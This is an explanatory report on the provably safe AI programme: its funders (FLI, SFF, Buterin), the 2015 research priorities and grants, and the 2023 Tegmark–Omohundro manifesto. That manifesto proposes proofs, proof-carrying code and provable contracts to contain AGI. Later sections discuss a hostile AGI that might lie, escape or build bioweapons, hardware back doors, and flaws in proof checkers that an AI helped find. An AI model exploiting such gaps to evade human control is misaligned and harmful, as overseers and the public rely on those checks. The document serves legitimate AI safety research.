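# The Future of Life Institute and Allied Donors as Patrons of Provably Safe AI

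## The organisations, the people and what a safety proof is

Provably safe AI is the proposal that a powerful AI system should act only where a machine-checked mathematical proof shows that it meets a written safety requirement. It borrows from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise description of its task for every input the description covers. Chip makers and the builders of some safety-critical software have used formal verification for decades, but extending it to AI in general is a newer and far more disputed idea.

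Tegmark and Omohundro made the boldest version of the argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they argued that building AI that provably satisfies human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They thought the approach would soon become feasible because advanced AI could do much of the work in formal verification and mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs).

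One of the two, Max Tegmark, was then president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does policy work and makes grants. He also has a second, much smaller non-profit that works on proofs directly. So the idea's best-known advocate has also held a senior position at a funder of AI safety research, and some donors in the field are his long-standing colleagues.

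### Who the people and organisations are

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. They were Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University; and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists the same five as its board. The staff has grown a good deal, and most of it now works on policy, communications and operations.

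Many descriptions of Tegmark's role at FLI are out of date. Each of FLI's annual tax returns from 2014 to 2024, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, names him as president. He is now "Founder and Chair", and Aguirre is president and chief executive. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* also gave Aguirre that title in September 2026. Tegmark is also a professor with his own research group and has written two bestsellers, *Life 3.0* and *Our Mathematical Universe*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, his recent safety research concerns mechanistic interpretability and "guaranteed safe AI", a later and broader approach related to the 2023 proposal.

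Tegmark's second non-profit is the Beneficial AI Foundation. Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, an entry in a directory of US charities, lists Tegmark as the foundation's unpaid president and classes it as independent, meaning it is not a subsidiary of FLI. He therefore presided over both organisations in 2022, when the foundation began with no revenue and $821 of expenses. It has since paid for staff research, university partnerships and a Buterin Fellowship, according to *Software Engineer*, a job listing carried by Effective Altruism New Zealand. The listing was for a programmer to work with Bryan Parno of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the people behind Verus, a tool for verifying code in the programming language Rust. Tegmark was still involved in February 2026, when Helia advertised a research post at the foundation on the Effective Altruism Forum to work "with Max Tegmark and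 colleagues".

Tallinn is both an FLI director and the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". SFF collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, established it with Tallinn's support. Its first $2 million or so, in 2019, came from Tallinn through another non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

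Tallinn was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) until recently. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him as the sole funder. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him on more than half of the grants. Moskovitz's amounts in SFF's list for that year add up to roughly $29 million, and SFF expected the main round to distribute $63.64 million, so the two men now give on a similar scale. Tallinn does not pick the grants himself. His published priorities guide a changing group of independent assessors, who are free to support work outside those priorities and sometimes do.

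Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, is a physicist and AI researcher. The Decoder, an AI news site, introduced him as founder and chief executive of Beneficial AI Research, a startup that aims to develop useful and safe AI. The company is separate from Tegmark's similarly named Beneficial AI Foundation, which is a charity.

### Money and conviction

These overlaps raise the question of whether the money or the claim came first. Funders may have shaped the claim by rewarding people who argued for proof over other approaches, or the claim may have attracted the money, as any bold research programme tries to do. A few people may also have believed in proof already, and that belief may have led to both the paper and the grants.

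Tegmark certainly held the belief himself. In *Max Tegmark*, a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he wrote that he would trust a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people, only "if I can prove it" to be beneficial. His reason was that even a very clever system cannot do the impossible. The statement is undated, so we cannot tell from it whether his conviction came before the funding or developed alongside it. Evidence for the order of events has to come from what FLI asked researchers to work on in its early years and what the donors were supporting before 2023.

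Gifts to FLI are different from grants made by FLI, and most grants for AI safety have nothing to do with proofs. A combined total would therefore be of very little use for working out who paid for provable safety.

### The parts of a safety proof

A safety proof involves four things. The *system* is whatever someone wants a guarantee about, usually a program and sometimes a chip or a machine. The *specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps from a description of the system to the conclusion that it meets the specification. The *proof checker* is a small program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

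Take a function that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to return the larger one. Call the result *r*. A programmer might write this specification:

*r* ≥ *a* and *r* ≥ *b*

It looks right, since the larger of two numbers is at least as large as each of them. Now suppose the program returns |*a*| + |*b*|, the sum of the two numbers with any minus signs removed. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8. That is plainly not the larger of 3 and 5, and yet the program meets the specification for every possible input. The proof is short:

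1. No number exceeds its absolute value, so *a* ≤ |*a*|.
2. An absolute value is never negative, so |*a*| ≤ |*a*| + |*b*|.
3. Therefore *a* ≤ |*a*| + |*b*|, and the same argument with the letters exchanged gives *b* ≤ |*a*| + |*b*|.

A proof checker would accept this, correctly, because each step is valid. The mistake is in the specification, which leaves out part of what "the larger of the two" means. One more condition repairs it:

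*r* ≥ *a* and *r* ≥ *b* and (*r* = *a* or *r* = *b*)

The answer 8 now fails, because it equals neither 3 nor 5. Only one answer can pass for any pair of inputs. If *r* equals *a*, the condition *r* ≥ *b* means that *a* ≥ *b*, and the case where *r* equals *b* is symmetric. A program that returns *a* when *a* ≥ *b* and returns *b* otherwise meets the new specification, and the proof checks those two cases.

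A proof is only as good as its specification. A more rigorous proof would not have revealed that the first specification was too weak; a person had to notice that by looking at it. This is easy when the specification concerns two numbers, because a person can try it on 3 and 5. But according to The Decoder's summary of their paper, the specifications that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind are supposed to encode human values and preferences, and nobody can check a formula for human values that way.

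The same proof can also mislead in a less obvious way. The three steps above treat *a* and *b* as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, adding 2,000,000,000 to itself in that format gives −294,967,296, because the total wraps round past the maximum. The result is smaller than both inputs, so the program breaks the property that the proof was supposed to guarantee. *Provably Safe AI*, an essay on projects in this field, says that tools like Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, need an accurate specification of both the desired behaviour and what the programming language itself does.

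### How proof differs from testing

Most software is tested but not proved correct. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. For the function above, with 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs. A computer that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to try them all, so testers try a sample and hope the program also works on the rest.

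Testing is often enough, but it can miss a rare fault. Suppose someone hides an exception in an otherwise correct function, so that it wrongly returns zero only when *a* is 1,234,567 and *b* is 7,654,321. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting that pair. A proof cannot miss it, because the argument must hold for every value of *a* and *b*, and no valid argument exists while the exception is there. This difference matters most when the fault is deliberate, or when an opponent is searching for the one input that causes harm.

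Testing is still useful after a proof. A single test with 3 and 5 would have exposed the |*a*| + |*b*| program, which passed its proof. The tester has an informal idea of the right answer, including the parts that nobody wrote down, while the verifier has only the specification. In practice the two methods catch different mistakes, so a careful engineer would want both.

### Hard to find, easy to check

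Proofs are also attractive for AI in particular because they can be extremely hard to find but are routine to check. Suppose that there are 50 permitted moves at each point in a proof, and that the shortest proof takes 20 moves. There are about 10³⁴ sequences of that length, far too many to try blindly, so finding the proof takes insight or a great deal of computing. The checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 moves follows the rules.

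Whoever writes a proof need not be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any invalid step, whether it comes from a brilliant mathematician, a careless student or an AI system with hidden aims. Tegmark and Omohundro can therefore propose that powerful AI should write the proofs about AI.

A safety proof still requires trust in the specification, for the reasons above, and in the checker. Lean, which many mathematicians use to write machine-checked proofs, has a checker with a small core that specialists can inspect line by line. Dafny passes logical questions to an automated solver, a large and complicated program whose answers users mostly have to trust. People describe the output of both tools as "verified", but Dafny's output depends on more software that users have to trust.

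Tegmark separates two jobs that AI might do with such tools, both of which leave people responsible for the specification. In the easier one, which he described in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, a person writes the program and the computer proves that it meets the specification. In the harder one, which he and his colleagues call vericoding, people write only the specification, and the AI produces both the program and its proof.

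The choice of system also matters. A modern neural network consists of numbers adjusted by training, and people have great difficulty saying what it computes, let alone proving things about it. The Beneficial AI Foundation's core idea, according to the advertisement that Helia posted, is to deploy code that an AI has written and verified, and that implements the algorithms and knowledge machine learning discovered. The neural network helps make the product but isn't part of it, so nothing has to be proved about the network.

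Tegmark's ambition goes beyond correct code. Speaking for FAR.AI in *Provably Safe AI*, he set aside "the weak sense of persuading some judge" and said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. His examples were an adversary who hacks nuclear codes or designs a pandemic. For that kind of guarantee, the system includes hardware, people and anything else that could affect the outcome, rather than just a function with two inputs. The proof therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of those surroundings, and it applies only to the world as described. If the real world differs, the guarantee can fail as it did for the 32-bit numbers, where every step of the reasoning was correct but the computer did a different kind of arithmetic.

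## 2014–2022: Verification as one research priority among several

FLI's leaders knew early on that a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about that world are correct. Tegmark co-wrote a description of this problem in the 2015 document that set out what FLI wanted researchers to study. The document presents formal verification as a worthwhile area of research, but it is only one of four headings for technical work and comes with several warnings.

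### The 2015 research priorities

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, drew on comments from attendees. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI described the priorities document as the basis for its grant programme.

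Much of the paper concerns jobs, law and ethics. The part on making AI robust has four headings:

- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
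- **Control:** how people can correct a system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues pointed to two successes in verification. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware and other software), which its developers had proved to match a formal specification. The other was HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build high-assurance software with formal methods. Russell and colleagues hoped that AI systems could run on verified software like this. They also thought it should be possible to verify the design of the AI itself, particularly if it consists of separate components, because guarantees about the parts can then be combined into guarantees about the whole. But they admitted that researchers lacked the formal "algebra" to define, explore and rank the possible designs.

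They then explained why AI is harder to verify than a kernel. Engineers prove ordinary software correct for a fixed, known type of machine, but a robot works in surroundings that are "at best partially known by the system designer". Engineers could instead prove that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. This guarantee is weaker, because a robot that reasons perfectly can still drive into a glass door that its sensors missed.

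Learning adds another difficulty. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of a different kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error rate will be at most ε. In the simplest textbook case, the system chooses one rule from a finite set *H* and the chosen rule fits all the training examples. The number of examples that suffices is then

*n* = (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If each rule takes a million bits to write down, and both ε and δ are set to one in a million, the formula gives about 693 billion examples. These must all come independently from the same conditions that the system will face later. Russell and colleagues called such sample sizes "prohibitively large".

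Russell and colleagues' discussion of validity matters most for the later argument about proof. They wrote that a verification theorem for an AI has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A verified system can therefore still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. They added that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

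That is a serious limit for anyone who hopes to prove that a powerful AI is beneficial, and Tegmark acknowledged it as a coauthor eight years before the 2023 paper. The 2015 paper also made only a modest recommendation, that it was "desirable", when possible, for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars to be verifiable. It did not present proof as the only route to safety.

### What the 2015 grants paid for

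After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for AI safety research. FLI planned to distribute $6 million of it in a first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000. Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) reports that on 1 July 2015 FLI announced "about $7 million" for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution together make up that total. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now puts it at $6.5 million.

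Going by the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, three of the 37 projects were about formal proof. Alex Aiken of Stanford wanted to prove AI algorithms correct, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon wanted to speed up proofs about machines such as cars and aircraft, and Ramana Kumar wanted to study AI systems that reason about their own successors. A fourth, led by Stefano Ermon, is a borderline case. He proposed methods for probabilistic reasoning that would supply "certificates" of accuracy, as formal verification does, but he was working on approximate calculation rather than proofs about programs.

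Aiken received $100,813 and Platzer $200,000, together about 4% of the $7 million. Kumar's grant raises the share, but only to about 7% even if it had matched Platzer's. FLI recommended $1.5 million for a centre for AI strategy under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and $111,757 for teaching rationality skills to AI researchers, which is more than Aiken received. None of the projects FLI gave as examples in its announcement was about verification.

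FLI even funded a critic of the proof-based approach, which suggests that it did not put proof above everything else. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, objected that proofs about self-improving AI rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into logical paradoxes. He also thought that finding provably beneficial improvements would take either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search. He proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes and testing each one against experience.

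Ramana Kumar's grant funded work on the paradoxes that worried Steunebrink. If an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, then before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, that system has to prove its own reliability. This includes proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent proof system above a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency.

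Löb's theorem, a related result, shows that such a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The first AI therefore can't give its successor general approval in advance. Logicians had proposed partial workarounds, and Kumar planned to implement them in software to see how they worked.

Platzer's project was much closer to ordinary engineering. His tool, KeYmaera, proves properties of systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. For example, a car with speed *v* and brakes that slow it at a rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so a safe controller must begin braking before the remaining distance falls below that. At 20 metres per second, with *b* at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres. On ice, *b* might fall to 1, and the car would need 200 metres. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption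 φ about the brakes would be false.

Engineers had already used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, although this took considerable effort. With the FLI grant, Platzer's group released a successor, KeYmaera X, as open-source software and added ways to reuse parts of a proof. Nathan Fulton and Platzer also published a paper in 2016 on proof certificates that others could check independently. Revathi Kumar listed these results in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016) after the grant's first year. Modelling AI-based systems was planned for the second year, and the grant had not yet produced a proof about a new AI system.

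Small grants may often have helped people who already worked on proofs rather than turning many new researchers towards the subject. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) put the average budget of many three-year projects at around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Its staff had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as AI safety, but they named no projects, so we can't tell whether they meant the verification grants.

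### Proving that a learning system does its mathematics correctly

Aiken's proposal is a good example of what proving an AI system correct meant at the time. He planned to work on probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain quantities as points in a graph and link the ones that directly affect each other. A medical model might link a disease to its symptoms. *Inference* means calculating the probability of the disease from the observed symptoms. Forty yes-or-no quantities have about a trillion combinations, so practical algorithms use shortcuts.

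According to the Future of Life Institute's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, Aiken planned to write and verify four such algorithms. "Correct" means something different for each:

| Algorithm | How it works | What a proof could show |
|---|---|---|
| Junction tree | Groups quantities into clusters and passes summaries between them | The answers equal the exact probabilities |
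| Gibbs sampling | Redraws one quantity at a time at random, given the others | The samples follow the right distribution in the long run |
| Mean field | Fits a simpler model that treats quantities as independent | No update makes the fit worse |
| Loopy belief propagation | Passes messages round a graph that contains loops | If the messages settle, neighbouring answers agree with each other |

Gibbs sampling has the shortest argument. Take two quantities, *x* and *y*, with the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). One step of the algorithm keeps *y* and draws a new value *x*′ from *p*(*x*′ | *y*). If the old pair followed *p*, the probability of the new pair is

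Σₓ *p*(*x*, *y*) · *p*(*x*′ | *y*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x*′ | *y*) = *p*(*x*′, *y*)

The new pair therefore also follows *p*. The same argument applies to redrawing *y*, so once the pair follows *p*, it continues to do so after every update.

But the algorithm may never reach it. Suppose *x* and *y* are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If the algorithm starts at (0, 0), redrawing *x* while *y* is 0 can only give 0, and the same is true of redrawing *y* while *x* is 0. The algorithm stays at (0, 0) forever, so its samples never include 1. The proof above is still valid, but it leaves out the condition that the algorithm can get from any possible state to any other.

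FLI listed no publications or other results in its profile of the project, *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. The closest published work is Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill presented in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Certigrad follows the method that Aiken proposed but applies it to a different algorithm. All three researchers were at Stanford, and they thanked FLI for a grant that they identified only by number. Liang had his own FLI grant, so the acknowledgement doesn't establish that Aiken's project paid for the work.

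Certigrad trains neural networks and similar models. Training depends on the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if one adjusted each of its numbers slightly. Some models include random steps, so the program can only estimate the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues proved in Lean that these estimates are right on average:

E[bprop(*g*, θ, *X*)] = ∇θ E[cost(*g*, *X*)]

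Here *g* is the model, θ its adjustable numbers, *X* the values that come up in a random run, and *bprop* the program that estimates the gradient. E means the average over all runs, and ∇θ means the gradient with respect to θ.

They used the function log(1 + *e*ˣ), whose gradient is *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ), to show how a proof exposes a mistake. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes the gradient as 1/(1 + *e*ˣ). After a few steps, Lean reduces the proof to the claim that the two expressions are equal for every *x*. They aren't, so the proof fails, and the programmer can see the correct formula in the failed claim. A test at *x* = 0 would have missed the error because both expressions equal one half there, although at *x* = 2 they are about 0.88 and 0.12.

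The method also exposed two errors in a short piece of code that the authors had written to make the program faster, and several missing conditions in their specification. They had to choose their starting assumptions carefully, because even a seemingly harmless rule such as *x*/*x* always equals 1 lets one prove that 0 = 1 by setting *x* to zero. The finished system took only 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through a standard set of handwritten digits.

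Certigrad's proof is about ideal real numbers, but the program runs on rounded ones and relies on an unverified library for its matrix calculations. Engineers are still working on this gap, and *TorchLean* (2026) is a newer attempt to define, run and verify neural networks inside Lean. A more basic limit is that the theorem covers the training program and not the behaviour of the trained model, which can be harmful even if every gradient was calculated perfectly.

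### Buterin's gift

FLI was a small organisation until 2021. Its revenue from 2014 to 2020 totalled about $13.5 million, based on the tax figures in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on a website that profiles advocacy groups. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. FLI's assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million a year later.

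FLI's total revenue for 2021 was $549,531,672, about $116 million less than the $665.8 million usually given as the value of the gift. The most likely explanation is that $665.8 million is what the donated cryptocurrency was worth when it arrived, and $549.5 million is closer to what FLI had after selling it. A US charity records donated cryptocurrency at its market price on the day it arrives. If it later sells the coins for less, the loss reduces its total revenue for the year. A loss of this size is plausible because selling a very large holding tends to push the price down.

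Neither figure measures spending on research, let alone on proofs. FLI's expenses for 2021 were $16.1 million. InfluenceWatch reported that FLI turned most of the gift into an endowment and used the rest for a multi-year grant programme on reducing "existential risks". That purpose could include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and does not single out formal methods. The gift also made FLI much less dependent on new donors. In 2023 it took in $624,714 and covered the rest of its costs from Buterin's money.

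### When Tegmark and Omohundro came to believe in proof

In his 2014 article *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy": using formal methods to build limited AI systems that are provably safe, then using those systems to help build more powerful ones, with high confidence in safety at each stage. FLI's revenue that year was $201,329 and it had not yet held its first grant round, so its grants cannot have given him the idea.

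Tegmark was publicly interested in verification by 2015, but as one approach among several. His statement that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial goes much further, and he probably wrote it years later. FLI's copy of the photograph beside the statement dates from August 2020, although the text may be newer. In the same text, Tegmark mentioned "hidden symmetries" as a recent subject of his group's work, and he and Ziming Liu released the paper *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* in September 2021. If he meant that work, he may well have written the statement after Buterin's gift.

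The timing alone therefore can't show that Tegmark reached his stronger view before FLI became rich. There is also little sign that donors pushed him towards it. Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a grant round that gave proof a small share, and Buterin's money went to a much broader purpose. Tegmark's own research is a more direct explanation. In the same statement he wrote that the best hope for beneficial AGI was to replace "black-box neural networks" with systems that people can understand, and his group at MIT was already trying to extract formulas from trained networks. Someone who expects that work to succeed has a reason to think that proofs about powerful AI will become possible.

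## 2023: The argument that only proof can make AGI controllable

Tegmark and Omohundro dated their paper 6 September 2023 and called it a manifesto. They traced the approach to Omohundro's earlier work on formal methods and to *Intelligible Intelligence*, Tegmark's 2018 talk at an AI conference. If so, Tegmark was moving toward this approach three years before Buterin's gift to FLI, although the talk's title suggests AI that people can understand, which is a weaker goal than AI that is proven safe.

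The acknowledgements mention no funder. Omohundro did thank 14 people for discussions, including Tallinn, Aguirre, Critch and Ramana Kumar, who had held one of FLI's 2015 grants. People close to FLI and SFF therefore discussed these issues with him before the paper came out, but that doesn't mean they paid for it.

### What no intelligence can do

The argument starts from the hard-to-dispute claim that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

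A sliding puzzle illustrates the point. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in order in a four-by-four frame, with the empty square in a corner. The player has to exchange tiles 14 and 15 and leave everything else where it was. Each move swaps the empty square with a neighbouring tile. The empty square can only return to its corner after an even number of moves, so any solution would need an even number of swaps. But exchanging just two tiles takes an odd number of swaps, so even a superintelligent player cannot solve the puzzle.

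But the player could still prise the tiles out with a screwdriver. The proof covers only sliding, so anyone who wants a guarantee about the final arrangement has to rule out the screwdriver too. Much of the 2023 paper is an attempt to rule out similar workarounds for AGI, which is why it covers software, chips, laboratory machines and even systems of government.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted this kind of limit because they assumed an adversary, either a hostile AGI or a person using one. A safety measure that stops today's attackers may fail against cleverer ones, whereas a theorem about the right thing is no weaker against a cleverer attacker.

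### Code that carries its own proof

The basic building block is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. Necula and Lee (1996) had already used it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* to let the core of an operating system run programs from untrusted sources.

One of their examples concerns a table with an entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. The user's program may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a stranger submits this program:

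1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, stop.
3. Otherwise, write to the data word.

To find out what needs proving, the operating system works backwards. Step 3 is safe if the program may write to the data word. The program reaches step 3 only when the tag isn't zero, so permission to write matters only in that case. Step 1 requires permission to read the tag. The whole program is therefore safe if

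*may read the tag* and (*tag* ≠ 0 ⇒ *may write the data word*)

The rules of the table grant both, so the proof is very short. If the stranger deletes step 2, the condition becomes "may read the tag and may write the data word". This doesn't follow from the rules, because the tag might be zero. The stranger then has no valid proof to attach, so the operating system won't run the program.

Once a program's proof has been checked against a public set of rules, the program can run at full speed with no further checks. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which are small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to happen only once. They thought the difficulty of generating proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Tegmark and Omohundro were betting that AI would remove this difficulty, and they wanted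 far more ambitious specifications, such as an AGI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

According to Tegmark and Omohundro, people would need to understand only the specification and the checker, which could be a few hundred lines long. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a real system in which users had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines in total, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various systems that run Java programs. But 1,865 of those lines stated the safety theorem, mostly by describing how the processor's instructions behave. The theorem was only that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never accesses memory outside its own area. Nobody knows how many lines it would take to state "don't drive humanity extinct", which Tegmark and Omohundro gave as an example of a complex requirement before turning to easier ones.

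The checker can also be wrong. Lean is now "the de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics, according to an award citation reproduced by Lean (2026). In July 2026 its developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Ramana Kumar, apparently the researcher whom FLI had funded, found the other. Kumar's bug was more serious, according to Lean, because it worked even against the procedure the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted people. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a different one in nanoda.

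The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, and the mistake was in the programming rather than in Lean's logic. Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different flaw, outside the kernel, that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. The 300-line checker Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind is much smaller than Lean's kernel and should be easier to get right. Still, an AI model of 2026 could already help find a flaw in a proof checker, which should worry anyone planning to use one to contain a superintelligence.

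Running several checkers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built two verified checkers for each proof format. Both checkers could still share a mistake in the specification. Human reviewers found real defects in the specifications, some of which came from the published standards. The checkers also relied on unverified compilers.

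### Machines that refuse

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted similar proofs about the machines that run the code. *Provably compliant hardware* provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only with a correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs with a valid proof. The designer starts with a blueprint, a model of the relevant physics and a list of what an attacker can do, and should end up with a device and a theorem about it. The user has to trust the physical model, the sensors and the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro described an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacturing, a rare instruction gradually charges it, and it eventually opens a back door.

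This part of the programme was still at an early stage a year later. In their 2024 essay on possible projects, *Provably Safe AI*, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would have a verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in six months.

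A *provable contract* uses secure hardware to control a physical action. Each request for the action must include the evidence required by the contract's rules, such as a digital signature or a proof about a program. The hardware checks the evidence, then allows or blocks the action. A *provable meta-contract* controls changes to the rules in the same way, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro described how this might stop a terrorist group that uses AGI to make a virus. The AI that designs molecules wouldn't produce the virus without a proof that it is safe for humans. GPUs wouldn't run an uncertified AI, DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a safety proof, and drones wouldn't take off to spread the virus. The group needs every step to work, so blocking any one of them would stop the attack.

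This works even if nobody understands the AI. A hostile and completely opaque system can submit any request, because the DNA machine checks the request regardless of who made it. That makes contracts more promising in the short term than proofs about an AGI's own reasoning. But they work only if someone can write the rule, which critics soon identified as the hardest part, and if the terrorists don't have access to an older machine that doesn't check requests.

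### Finding the proofs and replacing the network

The programme needs an enormous number of proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro said that verifying the seL4 kernel took "gargantuan effort", and they wanted AI to do such work quickly and at scale. With this approach, called vericoding, people would again have to trust only the specification and the checker.

Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism came from a calculation. If there are two choices at every step, a 40-step proof is one of 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. If the AI correctly guesses a statement that lies halfway along, it can look for two 20-step proofs separately. It then has to search only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ possibilities, or about 2.1 million, which is roughly 500,000 times fewer. Guessing the halfway statement is the hard part, but they thought language models might be good at it because programmers already break up their reasoning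 in a similar way.

They also pointed to recent progress, from an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of theorems from Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, in 2020 to a Meta system that reached 82.6% in 2022. Their forecast that AI would transform theorem proving has held up well. In September 2026, Trail of Bits mentioned in passing the "vast size" of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

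Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, so they wanted to transfer what a neural network had learned to ordinary software. They didn't expect this to make the system slower, because gradients give networks an advantage only during training, and ordinary software that follows the same algorithm might then run just as fast.

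One AI learns a skill. Another AI, with access to every number in the trained network, then uses mechanistic interpretability to work out the algorithm and rewrite it as a program. A proof shows that the program meets its specification. Safety doesn't depend on the translation being accurate. If the second AI misreads the network, the new program may be worse at its job, but it can't have a valid proof if it violates the specification.

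The approach assumes that a network's skill can be turned into a program orderly enough to prove things about. Three months later, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark demonstrated the approach with a network that had learned to add binary numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro also considered asking an AI to write out its own knowledge as code, but they worried that only an AGI might be able to do this, and by then it could be too late.

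The plan also has a gap here, because somebody has to train and run the opaque network before extracting anything from it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted powerful hardware to run only code with a safety proof, but they didn't explain where this training would take place or how people would stay safe during it.

### The challenge problems

Tegmark and Omohundro ended with 13 research problems and invited readers to work on them. They fall into four groups:

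- **Software (four problems):** automate formal verification; build a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs; verify programs that reason about probabilities; and extend verification to quantum computers.
- **Interpretability (two problems):** automate the extraction of algorithms from networks, and create test cases with known answers. One such test would be a network trained to sort lists, from which researchers have to recover the sorting method.
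- **Hardware and institutions (six problems):** develop a theory of provably compliant hardware; do the same for governance; prove that a device will detect tampering; make sensors reliable enough to trust; design hardware that is easy to inspect; and build networks of contracts that survive attacks.
- **Applications (one problem with several examples):** design AI that expires on a certain date, works only in a certain place or has access only to what it needs.

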